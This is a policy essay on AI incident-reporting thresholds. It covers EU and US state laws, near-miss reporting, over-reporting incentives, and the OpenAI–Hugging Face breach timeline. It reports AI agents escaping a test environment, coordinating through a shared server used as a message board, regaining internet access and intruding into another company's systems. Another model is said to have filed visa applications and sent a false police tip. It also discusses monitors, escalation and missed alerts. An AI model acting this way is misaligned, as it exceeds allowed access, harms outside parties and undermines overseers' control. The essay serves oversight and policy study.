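News trends can prompt a review as well. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, groups stories from the monitor into 14 themes and finds that some are getting more coverage, while others come and go or decline. If a theme has dropped out of the news, a company can check whether its own complaints about that harm have fallen too. If they haven't, journalists have probably stopped covering a harm that is still occurring.

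## Where should the line for mandatory reporting lie?

Incident trackers mostly record what journalists happen to notice. A law can instead require companies to report what they know, but legislators then have to decide which events it covers. If they set the threshold high, authorities will hear about few events before someone gets hurt, while a low threshold may produce more reports than analysts can read.

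### The lines drawn so far

The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported under two separate articles. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. Both use the same definition of a "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

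Only the Article 55 duty matters in practice today. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it since August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that recent amendments delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 73 applies to very little.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

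- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

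Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition with a shorter deadline, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An earlier New York bill went further. Its sponsor's office told the San Francisco Public Press that the bill could include events that had not yet led to harm (*California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*).

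The US has no comparable federal statute. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. On 15 October the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for these disclosures. It has 120 days for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), which would take it to about mid-February.

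The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent, but it can include incidents that harm nobody outside the company.

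| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Mostly from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | In force |
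| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | From the start of 2027 |
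| White House demand | Any incident involving a developer's models | Immediately | Process still in design | Legal force unclear |
| Federal key practices | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | Published |

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI agents that break out of their limits, so the White House may have no way to enforce its demand. That could change under draft legislation, described by PYMNTS, that would make developers report critical incidents to the Commerce Department.

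### What the high lines leave out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The break-in injured nobody, and most of the categories in the state's law, SB 53, require injury. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, but the company's leaders have since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

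OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this notice doesn't show the EU's duty to be much broader than the American ones. The break-in arguably did not cause any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

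The table applies three of the lines to this event, the visa applications, and an invented near miss. Except for the California officials' statement, the entries are interpretations of the definitions, not official decisions.

| Event | California | EU (general-purpose models) | Federal key practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to officials | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it | Control incident |
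| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| An agent finds a way out of a test, and a monitor stops it (invented) | Not reportable | Not reportable | Near miss |

California's law would not require reporting the signals in the invented queue either. The false entry in a patient's record, the router attack and the plan to stab someone all fall outside the law's four categories, even though the stabbing could kill someone.

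Shorter deadlines do not fix this, and they may not make reports arrive sooner. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovering an event would have saved a few days at most, because nearly all the delay came before the discovery.

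A reporting deadline would have helped more in Australia. OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. A legal duty to report would have needed to specify who should receive the report as well as when it was due.

### Near misses, tests and internal use

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and events during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. Its main argument is that the public learned about the recent breakouts through independent research, companies' own disclosures, the firms that agents had breached, and government evaluators, not through mandatory reports. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) adds that companies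 often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

One company's report can also help other developers find similar incidents of their own. Matias and Zhang describe how, after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found some that nobody had noticed or disclosed. This is good evidence that such reports are useful to other developers, and that usefulness is a better reason to require them by law than the regulator's own curiosity.

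The case for reporting near misses rests on experience in other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and its working definition of an incident includes near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent. Near misses occur more often than accidents, so patterns show up sooner. But the evidence that reporting them prevents accidents is mostly indirect. Flying became much safer after NASA began to collect pilots' reports, but engines, radar and training improved over the same decades.

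Volume is the strongest objection. The federal agencies define a control near miss as an occurrence that "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, which could include every blocked attempt to leave a test environment. A September 2026 Common Dreams headline, *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, gives an idea of the numbers. If 20,000 of those incidents became reports and each took two hours to read, reading them all would take 40,000 hours, a year's work for about 25 people.

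Many reports of near misses would also be repetitive. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials that encourage a model to leave its test environment, and the model tries to leave in 30 of them. Thirty separate reports would be useless to a regulator, but one report giving the model's name and the 3% rate might be quite informative. Any rule on near misses would need a counterpart to California's exemption for tests designed to provoke deception.

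Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, a hundredth report of a badly configured test would add little to the first ten. The early reports would still be useful, since several leading companies had evidently made the same mistake.

Whether to require reports of near misses and whether to require reports of incidents during testing are separate decisions. There is a strong case for including incidents during testing and internal use, because agents under test reached Hugging Face and the State Department, and a breach does the same harm to a company whether or not the agent is already on sale. Events that stayed inside the developer's own systems are much less urgent, and a summary of them would usually be enough.

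### When more reports carry less information

Banks have had a low reporting threshold for decades. They must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering, and they can face heavy penalties if they miss some. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models what happens when those penalties rise.

In the model, a bank monitors all its transactions but never knows for certain which are criminal. It can report a transaction or stay silent. A report reveals little about how strongly the bank suspected a crime, and the government cannot check what the bank knew. The bank pays a fine if it stays silent about a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but a needless report only creates some paperwork. With no fine, the bank has no reason to look for criminals. With a moderate fine, it looks and reports the most suspicious cases. With a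 very high fine, it reports nearly everything to be safe, and the government can no longer tell which reports the bank took seriously.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 signals, of which 20 have a 50% chance of being real, 180 have a 5% chance and 800 have a 0.25% chance. Each report costs $10,000 in staff time and legal advice. The company reports a signal when the probability that it is real, multiplied by the fine for not reporting, is more than $10,000. The regulator has time to check 20 reports and chooses them at random.

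| Fine for silence | Company reports signals above | Reports | Real cases among them | Real cases the regulator finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $1 million | 1% | 200 | 19 | 1.9 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 21 | 0.4 |

The highest fine brings in every real case, and the regulator finds almost none of them.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. With a fine of $10 million, the fee would have to be at least $500,000 before a company went back to reporting only its 20 most suspicious signals. A fee that high might deter a company from reporting a dangerous failure it had just noticed, so lower fines seem a much safer remedy for AI.

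Takáts found US data consistent with the model. Fines and reports rose from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, because prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, the median bank heard back from investigators on 4% of its reports. That figure probably understates how often investigators use the reports, because they can search them without telling the bank.

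AI companies may currently be reporting too little instead. In the example, the regulator always finds out about a real case. If only one unreported event in 100 comes to light, a fine of $10 million has the same effect as a certain fine of $100,000. Much of what happens inside an AI company leaves no trace outside it, and Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Crying wolf is therefore mainly a danger for a future law that combines a low reporting line with high fines and good detection.

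### A tip line with 36 million reports

The US tip line for online child sexual exploitation shows how a low threshold for mandatory reporting works at scale. Online platforms must report apparent abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023.

Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people from platforms, the tip line, the police and other organisations for an April 2024 study. Police officers said they had too many reports and could not tell which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe an account that had uploaded one illegal image, but only one would lead to a person who was abusing a child.

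The interviewees did not think the law required too much, but they complained that platforms often left out facts that would help to identify the suspect or to show that people were sharing an image as a meme, in outrage or as a joke. Platforms also sometimes failed to record whether an employee had looked at the file. If nobody at the platform has opened it, American limits on searches may prevent NCMEC from opening it and the police may need a warrant, so omitting this information can add days to a case. The study relies on interviews, so it can't show how often this happens, but people on different sides of the system described similar problems.

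The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, requires platforms to keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, which gives slow investigations a better chance. It also added child sex trafficking and online enticement to the reporting duty, and raised the maximum fine for a large platform's first deliberate failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. The wider duty and higher fine encourage the defensive reporting that Takáts warned about, though the fine applies only to deliberate failures, which should limit the effect.

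NCMEC also began letting platforms combine reports about a single viral image. Reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024, but the reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so combining them explains only part of the drop. NCMEC attributed some of the rest to encryption, which prevents platforms from seeing what users send.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC's tip line had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data for training AI models. NCMEC said it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not show where the material came from. Amazon said it had deliberately made its detection broad and expected many false positives. Amazon had done what the law required, but the police gained almost nothing from its reports.

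That is also the nearest thing to a public count of AI reports to an authority, but it covers illegal images rather than failures of AI systems. No authority appears to have published how many AI incident reports it has received under the laws in the first table, or how many staff read them. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, which may provide the first figure. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether these offices receive more reports than they can handle or none at all.

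### Urgent notices and periodic summaries

Drug regulation offers a well-tested way to set a low reporting threshold without giving analysts more than they can read. In the US, a manufacturer must report a side effect within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected. It sends the others in periodic reports, quarterly for a drug's first three years and then once a year. The regulator needs to look at only the 15-day reports straight away.

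*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI. A more specific proposal, in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Under this proposal, reporting the Hugging Face break-in would not be mandatory unless Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure.

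A better test for an urgent notice is whether someone outside the company could use the news to prevent harm. Hugging Face needed to know that an agent was in its systems, and other developers needed to know so they could check their own tests. The State Department needed to know that 20 visa applications came from a machine. If a monitor stopped an agent inside a test, the company would report the incident in a quarterly summary, with the number of attempts, the number of trials and the model version. The summary should be mandatory too, because a company with many near misses has the most reason to skip a voluntary one.

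Summary reports can hide the scale of a problem if the public cannot see them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device manufacturers send summaries of familiar problems to a non-public database. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the non-public one. Surgeons who searched the public records could not tell how common the malfunctions were. The FDA ended the programme and released millions of reports. An AI regulator that accepts summaries should publish the totals and ask for a full report when a company's count rises sharply.

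### Fields and formats

In Takáts's model, excessive reporting is harmful largely because the reports all look the same. If the invented company gave an honest probability for each signal, the regulator could start with the 20 most likely to be real and find ten real cases even at the highest fine. But a company that fears a fine could dishonestly mark every signal as urgent. Facts that someone can check later are more reliable than a company's own estimate of the danger.

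The tip line suggests which facts to require. For AI, a short list might include the model version, when the event happened and when the company found it, which outside systems the agent reached, whether a person has read the logs, and whom the company has already told. Software could reject forms with empty fields, but urgent notices should allow "not yet known" as an answer. Otherwise a company might wait until it has finished its own investigation, the reason OpenAI gave for its delay in Australia. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sensibly has companies send a brief first report, then updates and a final one.

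GovAI also calls for the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company that runs it. A reporting form can't do either by itself. Without these measures, a breached firm may not know which company to ask, and the logs may be gone by the time anyone asks.

A common format would also prevent duplicated work. From January, one event could require reports to California, New York, Illinois, the AI Office and perhaps a federal agency, each with its own form and deadline. Cybersecurity already has this problem. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. The White House task force has called for clearer reporting rules with less duplication, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a template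 for AI incidents, but Matias and Zhang point out that no standard exists yet. Experience with drug reports supports having one, since regulators can compare drugs only because manufacturers describe side effects in the same terms.

### Protection for early reports

A candid report can list what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that such a report would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI therefore recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly.

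The best-known precedent is a US policy that waives penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA, and the volume of reports suggests that pilots use it. But the policy covers individuals, who gain little from hiding a confusing runway sign, and companies may behave differently.

Airlines have a similar arrangement, which failed badly in 2007. Southwest Airlines told the aviation regulator that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the airline kept flying them for days afterwards and that a supervisor at the regulator accepted the disclosure anyway. A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore apply only if they stop the activity and fix the fault. GovAI also wants regulators to check that companies carry out their repair plans.

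Protecting companies from lawsuits over the reports they file also leads them to report concerns that are less likely to prove real. American law already gives banks this protection, which is part of why they risk so little by filing a needless report. The same protection would suit AI now, while underreporting seems the bigger problem, but it would need tighter required fields if reports began to pile up.

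The White House task force has so far given more detail on protecting a different group, firms that suffer AI-driven attacks. As part of a plan to limit their liability, it recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity flaws and incidents in good faith. This might have encouraged Hugging Face to come forward, but it is unclear whether it would have covered OpenAI. Constantin reports that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats is due to expire this month.

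### Paying for readers

A legislature can require companies to report, but the money for people to read the reports comes from a separate budget. One solution is to charge the companies. Takáts's fee per report would raise the money but discourage reporting. An annual levy based on a developer's size would avoid that problem, because the company would pay the same whether or not it reported.

The FDA's experience suggests that this can work. From 1992 drug companies paid fees for the review of their applications, and in return the agency used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. But faster approval does not mean that safety reports are read better, and companies that pay a regulator may expect something in return. Until 2002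 the law did not let the FDA spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Companies had lobbied for quicker decisions, and nobody with similar influence was waiting for side-effect reports to be reviewed.

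## Why were some warnings seen but not acted on?

Hiring people to read reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff saw AI agents misbehaving weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, an intrusion that fell below California's reporting threshold. A year earlier, the company had banned a ChatGPT user for conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and that user later killed eight people. OpenAI probably should have escalated the agents' misbehavior, but it is much less certain that it should have escalated the user's case.

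### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The agents worked in closed environments, first in training and later in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Apparently nobody told the leaders who handled the July incident |
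| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed the night before, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the known flaw |
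| 7 July | The server was running again with the fixes in place | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to ExploitGym, then to evidence of the break-in | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI took three more days to find out that its own agents were responsible.

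OpenAI reports the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it, or any threshold that the on-call staff applied. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains essentially no employee reasoning. Staff may have seen the scan as a benign trigger because ExploitGym requires models to attack software, so a security tool will often detect something like an attack during the test. That would be understandable, but it doesn't explain why the message board didn't worry them, since these agents were supposed to work separately.

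The response on 5 July was quick, and it would have been good if the only problem had been a faulty server. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and the responders had found it on 27 June. They therefore fixed the flaw the agents had used, but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. The company only later saw a wider problem with how its models tried to solve hard tasks.

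Evidence of what staff knew, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. The company invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the researchers had six days, and OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. That period excluded the sighting in May. Official investigations may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

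### Hugging Face's weekend

Several layers of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals, but the alerts did not get the high rating they deserved, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's detailed account. noze adds that nobody connected the signals during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), however, credits the discovery to an AI system that sorts alerts and had connected several of them.

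Both accounts can be right if the system made the connection late. The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July and were inside for about 58 hours. Their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off their access.

The agents' many failed attempts helped to hide the successful ones. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". Wohlstetter described the warnings before Pearl Harbor in much the same way. Investigators later recovered some 17,600 actions and grouped them into 6,280 clusters, not all of which involved Hugging Face's own systems. At ten minutes per cluster, one analyst would need about 1,050 hours, or 26 working weeks,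 to read them all.

A team can't ensure that warnings are acted on just by hiring more analysts, but it can agree to count several weak alerts about the same machine or account within a day as one serious alert. This rule would raise some false alarms, because a badly configured machine also sets off many weak alerts, but an analyst can usually recognise such a machine quickly.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should help with weekend attacks, but only if the system rates the alert as high-severity, and its failure to do so was apparently part of the problem in July.

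### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the break-in. The company promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It has also extended its monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works. These monitors had not covered the tests in which the incident occurred. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

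The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. The most important change is that OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had made a convincing case for stopping it, whereas under the new rule responders would be expected to pause it even if they were still unsure. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

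The rule can only last if severe false alarms are fairly rare. Suppose the monitors raise ten severe alerts a day, responders fail to clear two of them in time, and each pause lasts four hours. If the pauses don't overlap, testing stops for a third of every day. Researchers would soon press the responders to dismiss alerts more readily, and the company might end up with the old rule in practice. Recording how often responders dismiss alerts, and why, would at least help the company notice this change.

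OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But during its investigation, the company made its monitors better at recognising the specific behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, the claim shows that OpenAI could catch a repeat of the incident, but is much weaker evidence that it could catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

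### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), a company vice president, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required.

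The decision was apparently difficult. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated telling the police after the user described scenarios of gun violence over several days. That account comes from unnamed company sources, and O'Leary does not mention a debate. But 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* cites a company statement that OpenAI had considered a referral.

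The wording of the threshold matters. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found no "credible or imminent planning". O'Leary's version has "and" instead of "or", which is stricter because it would exclude a credible plan for an attack months away. The shooting happened about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was at fault.

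OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to consider the risk imminent. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. That claim is hard to judge without seeing the conversations, and it is easier to make now that the massacre has happened.

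O'Leary also dates the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, probably before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in use by then, a second look at recently banned accounts might have brought this one up again. The letter mentions no such review. Whenever a team lowers a threshold, it should search its closed cases for those that would now qualify, starting with the ones reviewers argued about.

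The ban also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. The company already had a system for finding banned users who return, but it missed this one. After banning the first account, OpenAI in effect closed the case. It could have kept the case on watch and reviewed it if the user returned, but that would have required a system able to detect the return.

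### Judging a decision by its outcome

Both decisions look worse once we know what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, known as hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He did not tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred.

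Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. Students who believed they knew the result also found some facts in the account more relevant when those facts seemed to explain it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

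People misremember their own forecasts in a similar way. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, if the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Interviewing OpenAI's on-call staff now would therefore be a poor way to find out how worried they were on 27 June. Any probability they wrote down that day would be much better evidence.

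OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The two claims are easy to confuse. Almost any signal could have led to a response, but whether it should have depends on what staff could reasonably have believed at the time and what they would have had to give up to respond.

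Fischhoff's figures suggest a rough correction. In both examples above, knowing the outcome multiplied the odds people gave it by about 2.5, so a reviewer can divide their own odds by 2.5 and see whether the decision still looks wrong. Nobody knows whether the effect is the same size for experts reviewing a real incident. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a reviewer now thinks there was a 20% chance on 27 June that the agents would go on to attack another company. Those are odds of 1 to 4, which the correction lowers to 1 to 10, or about 9%. If pausing the test for a day loses one point of research time and avoids an average of 100 points of harm when the danger is real, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1%. Pausing would have been right even if 98 out of 100 similar alerts had come to nothing. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its tests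 had set off, but the number makes little difference when the response is only a one-day pause.

It matters much more for a call to the police.

### What a lower threshold would cost

In the earlier example of a planned stabbing, one death counted as 4,000 points of harm and sending police to an innocent person's door counted as 100. At that rate, eight deaths count as 32,000. If the police can prevent half of such attacks, calling them is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 0.6%. But they are less likely to stop an attack that is still eight months away. If they can prevent one in ten, the threshold rises to about 3%.

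Some mistaken referrals also do far more harm than a visit. If one in 50 leads to weeks in custody, which we count as 5,000 points, the average harm of a mistaken referral doubles and the threshold rises to about 6%. Suppose a reviewer who knows about the shooting estimates a 5% chance that the account would lead to an attack. Correcting for hindsight reduces that to about 2%, which justifies a referral under the first assumption but not under the other two. Reasonable people could have disagreed about this case in June 2025, as OpenAI's employees reportedly did.

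OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts belonged to people who never attacked anyone, and that number is crucial here. Suppose the company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and five of those users later attack someone. The base rate is then 0.05%, and referring every account would send the police after 9,995 people who were not going to attack anyone. To reach a 3% threshold, a conversation would have to be of a kind that future attackers are about 60 times as likely to write as other banned users. A detailed plan naming a school and a date might be that distinctive, but several days of violent stories probably would not. A long debate among staff suggests that this account stood out from most, but they may have debated just as long about users who never hurt anyone.

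OpenAI now refers more cases to law enforcement, or at least says more about them. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the company's figure for July to September, a little over two a day. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It also did not say how many accounts its reviewers had considered, so we can't tell how selective they were. Two hundred referrals would be half of 400 accounts, but only one in 200 if the reviewers had considered 40,000.

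OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news stories as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil. According to the accusation, the farmer spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to kill his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son.

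His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for nearly eight weeks over something he would never have done. The lawyer's complaint is worth taking seriously either way, because the replies could help show whether ChatGPT was encouraging the man or helping him write a story. Platforms that report child abuse images have caused similar trouble for the police by leaving out context. Sending the whole conversation would take an analyst almost no extra time, though it would expose more of the user's private life.

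A lower threshold also harms people whom OpenAI never refers. Staff have to read more private conversations to decide which ones qualify. Some users tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because those thoughts frighten them, and they may stop if they expect a visit from the police. The chatbot then can't direct them to help, and nobody else learns that they need it.

Eight deaths have to be weighed against all this. There is a good case for making OpenAI's old threshold for referring accounts to the police somewhat lower, mainly because the requirement for imminence excluded plans that the police would have had the most time to investigate. But the case for referring every account that the company bans for violence is very weak. As a middle course, OpenAI could review doubtful accounts again after a month, or ask an outside specialist for a second opinion within a day.

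Canada has considered letting Canadian experts outside the company assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. These experts would know more about local services and would have no commercial reason to keep a case quiet. But they would need to work at weekends, and another group of strangers would be reading private conversations.

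In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes propose bringing chatbots under Canada's planned law on online harms. They note that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations several times in June 2025. A law could require companies to refer certain cases, but legislators would still have to choose the threshold, and heavy fines could encourage the same defensive reporting as in banking.

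### What more analyst time would have changed

Staff shortages explain surprisingly little of what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Would more analyst time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the tests | Detection | No |
| OpenAI missed the shooter's second account | Detection | Probably not |
| OpenAI did not tell the police in June 2025 | Judgement, under a strict threshold | No |
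| On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | Judgement, perhaps also authority | Quite possibly |
| Hugging Face's alerts kept too low a rating | Judgement and joining signals | A little |
| OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding the message board | Joining signals | A little |

OpenAI could have assigned a few analysts to the most likely source of trouble, although more analysts would not have made up for the missing monitors. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents stuck on an apparently impossible task were the most likely to look for a way around it. OpenAI worked this out only afterwards, but a team that runs such tests can list its unsolved tasks in advance and watch those first.

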